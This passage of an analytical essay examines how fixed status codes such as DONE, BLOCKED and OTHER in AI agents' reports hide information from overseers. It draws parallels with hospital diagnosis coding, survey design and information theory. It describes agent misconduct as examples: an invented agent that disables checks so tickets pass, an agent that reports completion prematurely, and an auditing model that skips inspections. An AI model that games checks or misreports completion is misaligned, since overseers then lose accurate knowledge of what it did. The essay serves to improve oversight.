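# Closed output categories for AI agents and what they hide from overseers

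## What a closed output category is and how overseers use it

A closed output category, or code, is a value that a reporter must choose from a fixed list when describing a piece of work. If an AI agent has to end each task by picking DONE, BLOCKED or FAILED, those values are codes. The numbers a hospital enters for each diagnosis on an insurance claim are also codes. The code list is the complete set of permitted codes and the rules for assigning them. Codes make large amounts of work countable and comparable because two cases with the same code look identical to the reader. This also causes most of the trouble with codes. The report omits whatever distinguished the two cases, so an overseer who wants that information has to look elsewhere.

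### The agent loop and the full record

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single request. It stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user.

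That last message may be a single sentence saying that the agent has added the file the user wanted. Bolin points out that the main product of the work is often the code the agent has written or changed on the machine. Such a message already leaves out most of the detail of the work, and replacing it with an entry from a code list, such as DONE, leaves out even more.

The full record is everything kept about a case: the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and the reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, calls this the transcript and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The true state of a task is the actual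 situation when the agent reported, established without relying on the report. In this example, it can be established by querying the database.

How complete a record is depends on what its designers choose to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Many deployed systems log much less. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

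An invented example, which later sections reuse, shows how many different outcomes a code list can group together. An agent works through software tickets (written requests for a fix or a change) and closes 16,000 of them in a quarter. It has three codes. DONE means the change is in place and every check that ran has passed. BLOCKED means the agent cannot continue until someone supplies permission or information. OTHER is a residual category for whatever fits neither.

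| What happened | Tickets | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and fully tested | 8,000 | DONE |
| Fixed and partly tested | 2,000 | DONE |
| Made to pass by disabling a check | 2,000 | DONE |
| Permission missing | 1,000 | BLOCKED |
| Information missing | 1,000 | BLOCKED |
| Contradictory request | 1,000 | OTHER |
| Unrelated security fault found | 1,000 | OTHER |

A supervisor with a dashboard sees 12,000 DONE, 2,000 BLOCKED and 2,000 OTHER. The seven kinds of case exist only in the full record.

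### Where codes appear and who reads them

Agents use some codes to report progress while they work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents end each message to a customer with one of four progress tags, running from NEEDS_INFO to COMPLETED. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a working draft by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), proposes a common way for agents to report their state to a server. It lists fourteen task states. Nine, including working, input-required, completed and failed, come from Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to delegate tasks to one another. The draft adds five more, including awaiting-approval and timed-out. Separate lists cover the agent's health and any restrictions on it, since an agent can be working on a task while short of budget or under quarantine. A change of state can also carry a reason code, such as clarification-needed, followed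 by a few neutral words.

Other codes control whether the agent's loop keeps running. Wang and colleagues examined what stops the loop in seventeen agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. In thirteen, the model generates the stop signal. In three, the framework computes the answer from its own structured state, and the documentation for the last was unclear on this. They chose the frameworks to cover the field, so the count doesn't estimate prevalence, but it does show that leaving the decision to the model is ordinary practice. The signal may be a set phrase in the model's text, a call to a special finishing tool, or a reply that contains no tool call. The last design treats every reply without a tool call as a report of completion.

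Codes can also record a judgement on an action or a claim. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a formal scheme in which every audit log entry records a verdict of approved, rejected or escalated, with room for the rule concerned and a line of explanation. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) classifies claims about an agent's conduct as SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or UNDECIDABLE.

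The reader of a code may be a person, a program or another model. Gosmar and colleagues expect human operators to watch a dashboard, while alerting software notifies staff and a scheduling program routes work away from struggling agents. A coordinating agent may read the same stream before deciding whether to isolate another agent. A human who doubts a DONE code can open the ticket, but a scheduling program acts on the code at once, so a wrong code does damage before anyone has looked. The draft keeps prompts, replies and user data out of its messages so that the status server does not become a second store of confidential material. As a result, a reader who has only the stream has little to check a code against.

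Under the draft, the server also does not rely on agents' reports alone. A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, so the server marks an agent unreachable when it stops receiving the agent's periodic signal that it is running. If an operator or a guardrail quarantines an agent, the quarantine overrides what the agent reports about itself.

### One hospital stay, from chart to payment

There is a much longer record of experience with clinical coding, the translation of medical charts into standard codes, than with AI agents. On 1 October 1983, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people, began paying most short-stay hospitals according to the category of each stay. *Medicare short-stay hospital services by diagnosis-related groups* (Latta and Helbing, 1991) describes the steps between patient care and payment.

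After a patient admitted with heart failure is discharged, the attending physician writes a narrative of the principal diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses and any surgery, and signs a statement that it is correct. The principal diagnosis is the condition found, after study, to be chiefly responsible for the admission. The hospital's coding staff then translate the narrative into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In those years, the claim had space for five diagnoses and three procedures. Medicare's contractor runs the claim through automated screens that pick out doubtful cases. Then a program called the Grouper assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG).

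The Grouper first uses the principal diagnosis to place the stay in one of 23 broad categories, in this case diseases of the circulatory system. It then considers surgery, demographic data, complications and the patient's status at discharge. It assigns this stay to DRG 127, heart failure and shock. If surgeons had also removed the patient's gallbladder, it would have assigned the stay to DRG 468, which is for operations unrelated to the principal diagnosis.

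Each DRG has a relative weight. A weight of 2.0 means that patients in the group cost, on average, twice as much to treat as the average case, and heart transplants had the highest weight of 1988 at 11.9225. In outline:

payment = relative weight × standard amount per stay

Medicare added money for exceptionally long or costly stays and adjusted the payment for features of the hospital, such as teaching duties. The core of the formula is still in use. *Early prediction of diagnostic-related groups and estimation of hospital cost* describes the payment as the weight multiplied by a base rate specific to the hospital. If the base rate were $6,000, a stay with weight 1.0 would bring in $6,000 and one with weight 1.5 would bring in $9,000. Some DRGs come in pairs, with and without complications, so a single secondary diagnosis can change the payment. The hospital keeps the difference if the payment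 exceeds its costs and bears any loss.

An agent's status report closely resembles this kind of coding in several ways. In both, someone who knows the case picks a code that someone unfamiliar with the case then acts on. The full record also survives in both, so a second person can re-code the case by assigning codes afresh from the record without seeing the original ones. Both kinds of reporter can come under pressure to choose one code over another.

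Hospital coding differs from an agent's closed categories in other ways. A medical chart is an account written by clinicians, whereas the program around an agent can log each tool call and result as it happens, in a form that other programs can search. This makes it feasible to re-code 16,000 tickets by machine, while re-reading 16,000 charts by hand would not be. However, hospital coding divides the labour. A physician writes the chart, a coder translates it into codes, the Grouper computes the group, and the payer can object. *An End-to-End Natural Language Processing Application for Prediction of Medical Case Coding* describes insurers sending codes back to the hospital for revision. In a simple agent, the same model does the work and picks the code, and that choice may end the run.

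Nobody pays an agent for its codes, but training plays the same role as payment. If developers reward a model during training for runs that end in DONE, or keep whichever version of the agent closes the most tickets, they select for any behavior that produces that code, not just honest completion. This can happen without the agent noticing that a code is rewarded, whereas a hospital's managers have to notice that a code pays better and act on it.

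### Three faults

A code can be accurate and still omit the fact a supervisor would most want to know. The 2,000 tickets that the agent got to pass by disabling a check are correctly coded DONE, because every check that ran has passed. More accurate coding would not reveal the disabled check, which a supervisor could discover only if the code list were changed or by looking at the record.

A code can also be wrong, meaning that the true state contradicts it. Wang and colleagues show a run in which an agent was helping a telephone customer with a slow data connection. The task required a speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the model called its finishing tool when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the program stopped. The surrounding software can also produce wrong codes. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, although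 a STUCK status exists for runs that cannot proceed. If an agent replies without a tool call halfway through its task, the log therefore shows the task as completed, even though the model never chose that code.

Whether a code is wrong or incomplete depends on how the code list defines it. If the rule for DONE required every check to stay switched on, the 2,000 codes would be wrong instead of incomplete, even though the agent had done the same thing.

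Drift towards reward shows up only across many cases, because each code may look defensible by itself. Code creep is the part of a shift in assigned codes that exceeds the change in the cases themselves. In 1983 hospitals placed 150,035 Medicare stays in diagnosis related group (DRG) 467, a catch-all for "other factors influencing health status". By 1988 the figure was 5,365. Latta and Helbing recount that between those years the agency running Medicare made the Grouper, the software that assigns DRGs, reject unsuitable principal diagnoses. The agency also ordered a review of every case in the group and cut its weight sharply. Many stays then moved to other DRGs, to the hospitals' financial gain. The patients are unlikely to have changed that much in five years, but the figures can't show how much of the drop came from more careful coding and how much from more profitable coding. *Trends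 in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* attributes at least $1.2 billion of extra payment in 2016 to shifts in assigned DRGs since 2012, though sicker patients could account for part of it.

### Auditability and monitorability

Overseers want a reporting scheme to offer both auditability and monitorability. Auditability is how readily someone can later check a report against the full record. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect properties of an agent's behaviour from what they are shown.

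Codes make reports easier to audit because they turn them into definite claims. Zhao calls a claim auditable when four things are in place before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The agent is reliable" isn't auditable because it doesn't identify a policy. "Every ticket coded DONE this quarter met version 1 of the DONE rule" can be auditable if the test server keeps its own log, so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for the first group of uses, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

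Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding whether a policy was followed requires a certain field, and none of the relevant steps in the record contains that field, the question is undecidable no matter how many events the log holds. For example, auditing a policy against disabling checks without approval requires a field for disabled checks. The three ticket codes have no such field, so an auditor who has only the codes cannot tell whether the policy was followed.

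Monitorability depends on what the overseer can see. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and treats it as a property of the monitor and agent together. In almost every setting OpenAI tried, monitors that read the model's written reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the foundations of current oversight to erode and lists four things an overseer can observe: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its external actions and the messages between agents. A status code alone gives the overseer less information than any of these.

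A scheme can therefore raise auditability and lower monitorability at once. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in multi-agent systems, had auditing models inspect 100 bundles of records. Of the agents' runs in those records, 44 contained planted risks. One model, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, returned 97 reports in the correct structured format but gave risk verdicts on only 18 of the 44. Together, the reports and the log of its tool use showed that the model had skipped much of the inspection. A simpler reader that wrote free text reported risks in all 44, but 55 of its 100 reports named no step where an auditor could look for the evidence. The comparison does not isolate the effect of format, and a reader that flagged everything would also score 44 out of 44. Still, in these results, whether a report found the risks was a separate matter from whether it had the correct format or was easy to check.

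Suppose an auditor draws 600 of the 12,000 DONE tickets at random and tests each against the rule. All 600 pass, so the codes are rated perfectly accurate. Yet about 100 of those tickets involve a disabled check, and a supervisor who sees only the codes cannot tell which. This information is lost when people read only the dashboard. An organisation that keeps the full record open beside the codes can avoid the loss, because a search for edits to the test settings would find all 2,000 cases in minutes.

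## Measuring how much a code list leaves out

An overseer can use information theory, the mathematical study of messages and what they convey, to measure how much information is lost when three ticket codes stand for seven situations. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To count the bits that a code list loses, the overseer needs a list of the situations worth telling apart, the frequency of each, and the rule that assigns codes to situations.

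### Entropy and mutual information

Learning that a case belongs to a situation with probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit if the situation makes up half of all cases and three bits if it makes up an eighth, because rarer news tells the listener more. Entropy is the average of these amounts, and it measures how uncertain someone is about a case before hearing anything about it. For a situation X,

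H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy is zero when every case is the same and highest when all the situations are equally common. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the situation that remains, on average, after someone has read the code Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the amount that the code conveys about the situation:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

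In the ticket example, one situation accounts for half of the cases, two for an eighth each and four for a sixteenth each. The entropy of the situations is therefore

H(X) = ½ × 1 + 2 × (⅛ × 3) + 4 × (1/16 × 4) = 2.25 bits

Three quarters of the tickets carry the code DONE, and an eighth each carry BLOCKED and OTHER, so

H(Y) = ¾ × 0.415 + 2 × (⅛ × 3) = 1.06 bits

In this example a given situation always receives the same code, so the codes have no randomness of their own and their entropy equals their mutual information with the situations. They convey 1.06 of the situations' 2.25 bits and lose 1.19. Most of the loss, 0.94 bits, comes from DONE, which covers three situations and most of the tickets. One in six DONE tickets involves a disabled check that the code doesn't reveal. BLOCKED and OTHER lose 0.125 bits each.

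Giving disabled checks a code of their own, say CHECK_DISABLED, leaves 10,000 tickets under DONE and raises the total to 1.55 bits.

These figures depend on the seven rows of the table. Splitting the 8,000 fully tested fixes into two equally common kinds, such as website fixes and database fixes, would raise both the entropy and the loss by half a bit without any change to the agent or the codes. Bits are useful for comparing code lists against one agreed set of situations, but a figure for the information lost means little without that set.

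### What later analysis cannot recover

An organisation that has kept only the codes may hope to get the detail back by analysing them more cleverly. The data-processing inequality rules this out. Let Z be anything that someone works out from the codes, such as a trend line, a statistical model's prediction or a language model's summary of the quarter. If Z depends on the situation only through the code, then

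I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Analyzing the codes can yield at most 1.06 bits of information about the situation behind a ticket, even with a larger dataset or a more capable model. Two DONE tickets are identical inputs to the analysis, so it can't tell which one involved a disabled check.

The inequality holds only if the calculation uses nothing about the case except its code. If tickets with disabled checks tend to close unusually fast, combining closing times with the codes can provide more information than the limit allows for codes alone. A supervisor can also use outside knowledge. If an earlier audit found that a sixth of DONE tickets hide a disabled check, and the share has held steady, the supervisor can estimate how many there were this quarter, but not which ones.

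### Bits and the decisions they change

Entropy depends only on how common each situation is, so it doesn't measure importance. A separate code for partly tested fixes would also raise the total to 1.55 bits, because they are as common as disabled checks. A separate code for the 1,000 unrelated security faults would add only an eighth of a bit, even though one of those faults may be the most urgent thing the agent found all quarter.

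A better measure of the loss is based on how the missing information would change the overseer's actions. For each code, the overseer picks the action with the best average result across the situations the code covers. The loss is how much worse the total results are than if the overseer had known the exact situation each time.

Suppose that a ten-minute review always reveals what happened on a ticket. An unnoticed disabled check leads to three hours of repairs, an unnoticed security fault leads to forty, and the other situations under DONE and OTHER need no action. BLOCKED tickets need the same handling under every list, so the totals exclude them. With the original codes, reviewing all 12,000 DONE tickets takes 2,000 hours, which is less than the 6,000 hours of repairs needed without review. Reviewing all 2,000 OTHER tickets takes another 333 hours. Someone who already knew what happened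 on every ticket would review only the 3,000 with a disabled check or a security fault, which takes 500 hours.

| Code list | Bits conveyed | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Original three codes | 1.06 | 2,333 |
| Adding a code for disabled checks | 1.55 | 667 |
| Adding a code for partly tested fixes | 1.55 | 2,000 |
| Adding a code for security faults | 1.19 | 2,167 |

The codes for disabled checks and partly tested fixes add the same number of bits, but the first saves five times as many hours. The code for security faults saves little, even with forty hours at stake in each one, because OTHER is small enough for the supervisor to read in full anyway. The time needed to find and repair a problem matters as much as how often it occurs. If an unnoticed disabled check took only five minutes to repair, a sensible supervisor wouldn't spend ten minutes looking for it, and the new code would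 save nothing.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they merge data from several trials, because they must recode each trial's variables into shared categories. *Pooling individual participant data from randomized controlled trials* describes a two-step check. The researchers first measured how closely each recoded variable followed the original, and accepted it if the original explained at least 80% of the variation, a threshold they call arbitrary. For variables that fell short, they tested whether using the recoded version as a control changed another variable's estimated effect by more than 10%. A variable could therefore lose much of its detail and still be acceptable if the later analysis gave similar results.

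### Clinical notes and diagnostic codes

Hospitals keep clinicians' free-text notes alongside codes, so their records can be used to measure how much the codes leave out. *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* covered 275,843 women with a pregnancy or delivery code at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Massachusetts. Of these women, 2,433 had a diagnostic code related to suicidal behaviour. Chart reviewers confirmed suicidal behaviour in 149 of 196 women flagged by the codes, or 76%.

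The researchers then drew 5,880 women at random from those without such a code. The notes of 1,120 contained at least one relevant term. Language-processing software flagged 486 of these women based on their notes, and chart review confirmed suicidal behaviour in 146 of the 486 (30%).

Scaling up both results suggests that the codes captured around one case in five. If the 196 women are typical of everyone with a code, about 1,850 of the coded women had confirmed suicidal behaviour. The 146 cases found among 5,880 uncoded women imply about 6,800 more in the whole uncoded group. The true share captured could be lower, since the software may have missed cases and some women's notes may never have mentioned the problem. Searching the notes also took effort, as reviewers had to read more than three charts for each case they confirmed.

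The codes had a place for these cases, and clinicians or coders had not used it. *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* also describes both conditions as frequently under-coded. (Codes that are present can be wrong too: by the lowest estimate it cites, from 5,543 charts, fewer than 59% of coded suicide attempts were real ones.)

Social circumstances show the same pattern. Homelessness can shorten life by 12 years, according to *Evidence of housing instability identified by addresses, clinical notes, and diagnostic codes*, so hospitals have good reason to know about it. ICD-10 has codes, beginning with Z59, for homelessness and other unstable housing. Yet O'Brien, Owen and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of ICD-10 Diagnostic Codes for Identifying Housing Instability*, cite five earlier studies suggesting that clinicians seldom use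 them. *Using natural language processing to identify the status of homelessness* points out that clinicians often write such circumstances into the notes instead. Billing may be part of the reason. *Supporting Emergency Department Patients Experiencing Homelessness* observes that an emergency department typically can't bill for homelessness as a primary diagnosis, although recording it can raise the level of service the department claims.

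The ticket example assumed that the agent would use a new code every time it applied. If the agent used CHECK_DISABLED for only a fifth of the tickets that called for it and coded the rest DONE, the gain would fall from 0.49 bits to about 0.07. A supervisor who saw 400 tickets under CHECK_DISABLED might also think those were all the tickets with disabled checks, which would be worse than having no such code and knowing it was missing.

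### Cutting a measurement into two groups

Some codes replace a quantity with a category. An agent that could report its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 may have to choose between HIGH and LOW, just as a doctor may record a blood pressure reading only as "hypertensive" or not. Statisticians call this dichotomising, and they have worked out how much information it loses.

Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real relationship, as much as throwing away a third of the data would. For a measure with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a median split multiplies its correlation with an outcome by √(2/π), or about 0.80. The share of the outcome's variation that the measure explains is multiplied by the square of that, so it falls to 64% of its former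 value. The 36% loss matches the figure in *Checking assumptions*, a discussion of how health researchers measure sex and gender, for two variables with a correlation of 0.4.

An uneven split loses more information than an even one. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes the statistician Jacob Cohen's demonstration that splitting a variable in two weakens its correlations more as the cut moves away from the mean. If LOW covers only the bottom tenth of a normally distributed measure, the two codes explain about 34% as much variation as the original measure. Uneven splits are likely in oversight because the cases that worry overseers are usually rare.

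Dichotomising also makes two nearly identical patients look very different if they fall on either side of the cut, and makes two patients at opposite ends of one group look identical. It also hides curved relationships, such as a risk that is high at both extremes and low in the middle. In an example from Altman and Royston, a model of a liver disease explained 31% more of the variability when it used patients' bilirubin levels (a blood measure of liver function) as numbers than when it split them at the median.

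Adding groups quickly reduces the loss. A normally distributed measure split into groups of equal size keeps about 79% of its explanatory power with three groups, 86% with four and 90% with five. This fits Altman and Royston's remark that the loss with four or five groups can be quite small. *Loss of power by degree of heaping in covariables* found in a simulation of rounded data that power fell as the rounding became coarser and was lowest with two groups.

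Cutting a number into categories can still be useful when someone has to act on it. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer research, accepts that decisions require categories but says that statistical analysis does not. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that even in analysis, thresholds fixed in advance can be a reasonable compromise when the outcome is rare, because a model using the full numbers may be unstable. Fixing them in advance is important because, as Altman and Royston warn, researchers who try several cuts and keep the one with the most striking result will exaggerate the difference between the groups. For an agent, the easy solution is to log the number and let the software derive HIGH or LOW from it, so that anyone can move the cut later.

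### Survey questions with and without a list

A list loses information by merging cases, and it can also change what the reporter says. Survey researchers have tested this by asking comparable groups of people the same question in a closed form, with a list of answers, and an open form, without one.

In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known experiments comparing open and closed questions, which Kalton and Schuman (1982) summarise in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. One question asked what people most preferred in a job. The closed form offered five categories: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. All but 1% of the closed-form answers fell within these categories, but nearly 60% of the open-form answers fell outside them. Almost half of the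 open answers named things that were not on the list and that practically disappeared in the closed form: pleasant work (15.4%), working conditions (14.9%), and satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%).

In the closed form, 59.1% chose accomplishment from the list, but only 21.3% of the open answers fell into the nearest equivalent category, "stimulating work". Advancement was the answer of 17.2% in the closed form and 1.8% in the open one. Presumably, some people whose own answer was missing from the list chose the closest option. Someone who read only the closed results would think the population was strongly interested in accomplishment and would see no sign that the list was incomplete.

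Schuman and Presser suspected that they had chosen poor categories, so they built a new list from the open answers and ran a second experiment. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said in the open form. The question format also changed comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the list, but the open answers showed no such difference.

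A list can influence people's answers even when they are free to give others. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the question listed five issues, including the economy, and people could also volunteer another, 58% chose the economy. When the question listed no issues, 35% named it. The options offered also affect whether people express uncertainty. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's book on such experiments reports results for a question about whether courts were too harsh on criminals. When the question offered "not enough information to say", 29.0% chose it. Without that option, 6.8% said they didn't know.

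These percentages come from human survey respondents and should not be applied to agents, but there is some evidence that closed lists affect language models too. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite an experiment in which models gave substantively different answers to a political test when they had to use a four-point scale than when they answered in free text. They also object that most such tests have no option for declining to answer, so a model's refusal cannot show up in the results. An agent with no code for "I am not sure this is finished" has much the same problem, because it cannot report that doubt through its codes.

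### Free answers have gaps of their own

Open answers can be inaccurate, as closed ones can. Someone who voted on the economy may not think to mention it until a list reminds them, so Pew's 35% could be too low, just as its 58% could be too high. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that well-made closed questions are sometimes more valid than open ones, and Schuman and Presser found no strong support for the idea that open questions are better. The wording of an open question can also narrow the answers in ways its author didn't intend.

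People leave things out of free answers for other reasons as well. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that people skip open questions more often because typing takes more effort than ticking a box. Haaland, Roth and colleagues, economists who favour open questions, warn in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (2025) that people may rationalise their choices afterwards, though they also cite evidence that people can often describe the main elements of a decision accurately. Agents also leave things out of their prose reports, so a supervisor can't assume that an agent would mention a disabled check in one.

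Researchers must also sort free answers into categories before they can count them. They have to draw up a coding scheme, apply it to every answer and check that different coders agree. According to *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), closed questions came to dominate surveys because this work was expensive, not because free answers had any proven weakness. Language models have made the work much cheaper. Wachter and colleagues let six models respond freely to 105 prompts and had another model sort the responses into four levels of agreement and "prefer not to answer".

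Counts from late coding, like any others, can't contain more information than the text they came from, by the data-processing inequality. But coding late keeps the text, so a researcher who thinks of a new category can go back and apply it.

Coding answers after they are collected also catches categories that nobody foresaw. When the polling firm Gallup asked Americans in late 1976 to name the country's most important problem, energy was not among the seven or so most common answers. By March 1977, after a winter of fuel shortages, 23% volunteered it, according to Resources' *public perceptions of the energy problem*. A list based on the earlier answers would probably have left energy out.

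In 1966, Schuman proposed the random probe, a way to combine closed and open questions. Interviewers ask everyone the closed question, then ask a few randomly chosen people to explain their answers in their own words. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend using it more widely because random selection lets researchers generalise from those few people to the whole sample at little cost.

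A supervisor could pick DONE tickets at random and read the full record of each instead of relying on the agent's own explanation. If one DONE ticket in six involves disabled checks, the chance that 30 random tickets include none of them is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4%. Rare problems need far larger samples. For a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one DONE ticket in a thousand, the supervisor would have to read about 3,000.

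## Choosing the categories

A code belongs on a list if its reader would act differently after seeing it. Anyone drawing up a list can start by noting who will read each proposed code and what that person will then do. In the ticket example, a supervisor would review a ticket coded CHECK_DISABLED but leave a fully tested fix alone, so the two need separate codes. Website fixes and database fixes can share a code unless different people have to follow them up.

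Medicare has published its reasons for choosing one large set of categories. As well as paying hospitals by DRG, it pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member they cover. If the sum were flat, insurers would profit by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones, so Medicare pays more for members whose diagnoses predict higher costs. *Risk Adjustment of Medicare Capitation Payments Using the CMS-HCC Model*, by Pope, Kautter and colleagues, describes the version introduced in 2004 and the ten principles behind it. The designers sorted more than 15,000 diagnosis codes into 189 categories, then left 88 of those categories out of the payment formula. Appendicitis was left out because, although it is serious, treatment usually ends it, so a case this year is little help in predicting the patient's costs next year, which is the formula's purpose. A hospital planning its operating theatres,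 though, would want to count appendicitis separately.

### Facts and judgements

The next test of a proposed code is whether a program could verify it from the state of the environment, without relying on anything the agent wrote. Most codes can be only partly verified this way.

| Code | What software can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DONE | Whether the change is in place and the checks passed | Whether the change does what the requester wanted |
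| CHECK_DISABLED | Whether the test settings changed | Whether the agent had a good reason |
| BLOCKED | Whether a system refused access | Whether the agent could have found another way |
| SECURITY_FAULT | Whether a test reproduces the fault | Whether the agent looked hard enough for others |

A category is discretionary if assigning it depends largely on the reporter's judgement or diligence. SECURITY_FAULT depends on diligence, since a quarter with no such codes may mean that there were no faults or that the agent never looked for them. A more precise rule can sometimes replace judgement with a fact that can be checked. For example, "fully tested" is a matter of opinion until the code list names the tests that must run, and a program can then look for those tests in the log.

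Pope and colleagues' tenth principle excludes discretionary categories from payment. If insurers or doctors can assign a diagnosis freely, payments follow coding habits instead of illness, whether or not anyone intends it. The designers therefore excluded vague symptoms, and conditions such as osteoarthritis where doctors vary in what they treat and record. This lost some predictive power, because a discretionary diagnosis can still help predict future costs. The excluded diagnoses stayed in the classification because the ninth principle requires a category for every diagnosis code, even if the category pays nothing. An agent's code list can likewise include a code such as LOW_CONFIDENCE for supervisors to read, but developers should leave it out of any score they use for training.

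The 2004 formula still contained some doubtful categories. A diagnosis of protein-calorie malnutrition added $3,818 to a member's predicted annual cost, about twice as much as a heart attack did. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, compared insurers' coding with coding in traditional Medicare, which pays doctors for services rather than according to these categories. Insurers reported severe malnutrition less often than traditional Medicare did, but mild and unspecified malnutrition much more often. CMS considered separating severe malnutrition from the milder forms, but the coding varied so much that it removed the whole category from payment in a revision known as V28 (CMS 2023).

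V28 also removed angina pectoris (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) because patients with little more than chest pain could receive the diagnosis. It removed narrowed leg arteries with intermittent claudication (pain on walking) because some patients don't know they have it until someone screens them. The more severe forms of both conditions, unstable angina and narrowed leg arteries with ulcers or pain at rest, still count towards payment.

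Diabetes posed a different problem. Insurers placed many more patients than traditional Medicare did in the category for diabetes with chronic complications. CMS gives the example of an automated urine test that finds protein, which can put a patient in that category even when the finding doesn't affect treatment. V28 gives all three main diabetes categories the same weight, so recording complications no longer raises the payment. The example shows that checkable evidence isn't enough by itself, since anyone can check the urine result. Similarly, if software confirmed a TESTS_ADDED code by counting new test files, an agent could pass the check by adding empty files.

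The American College of Cardiology (2023) opposed both the removals and the equal weights, warning that they could distort assessments of patients' risk. Another respondent told CMS that people with angina cost more than twice as much as a typical Medicare patient. Others argued that equal weights for diabetes broke the fifth principle, which favours specific coding. CMS replied that it had to trade some principles off against others, and that when a category leaves the formula, the weights of the remaining ones rise to keep total predictions accurate. Angina may well predict high costs among patients whose doctors had no financial reason to record it, but the prediction can weaken once recording it raises payments.

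Checking a report against the record also has limits when the reporter wrote the record. Pope and colleagues explain that under the 2004 rules, auditors would confirm that a doctor had entered the diagnosis and that coders had followed the rules, but would not ask for test results. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* proposes paying insurers only for the condition treated at each visit, plus other certified conditions that raised the cost of treating it. Insurers would get nothing for diagnoses that someone had merely observed or recorded. This would tie the code to evidence besides the doctor's statement, because treatment leaves other traces, such as prescriptions.

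### How many codes

The first few codes usually provide most of the benefit. Pope and colleagues added disease categories to their formula one at a time, choosing whichever most improved its prediction of individual patients' costs. Age, sex and a few other personal details explained 1.69% of the variation. Adding heart failure raised this to 4.11%, and then chronic lung disease raised it to 4.94%. After that, the gain from each new category shrank quickly.

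| Disease categories | Share of the 101-category formula's explanatory power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 30 | 90% |

The designers nevertheless kept 70 categories. A shorter list would have left out many rare, expensive conditions and penalised insurers that enrolled people who had them. A condition that affects very few patients barely affects an average over all patients, just as the security faults barely affected the bits in the ticket example. But a category with very few cases gives an unstable estimate of cost, so the third principle requires adequate sample sizes. The same trade-off applies to agents. A rare code is worth having if each case needs urgent action, but a supervisor can't learn much from a trend in a code that appears four times a quarter.

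A revision can also add categories while covering fewer diagnoses. V28 increased the number of payment categories from 86 to 115 but reduced the number of diagnosis codes that count towards payment from 9,797 to 7,770. Most of the removed codes were for mild, temporary or unspecified conditions, and the tenth principle accounted for only 75 of the 2,236 removed.

### When the reporter wants a different outcome

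More codes don't always bring more information if the reporter gains from being believed. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows the state of affairs sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. Economists call this cheap talk because the choice of message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check whether the message is true.

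In the standard version, the state is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For an agent, θ could be the share of a job it has completed. The supervisor chooses an action a, such as how far to rely on the work, and wants it to match θ. The agent wants it to match θ + b, where b is the agent's bias:

supervisor's payoff = −(a − θ)²

agent's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

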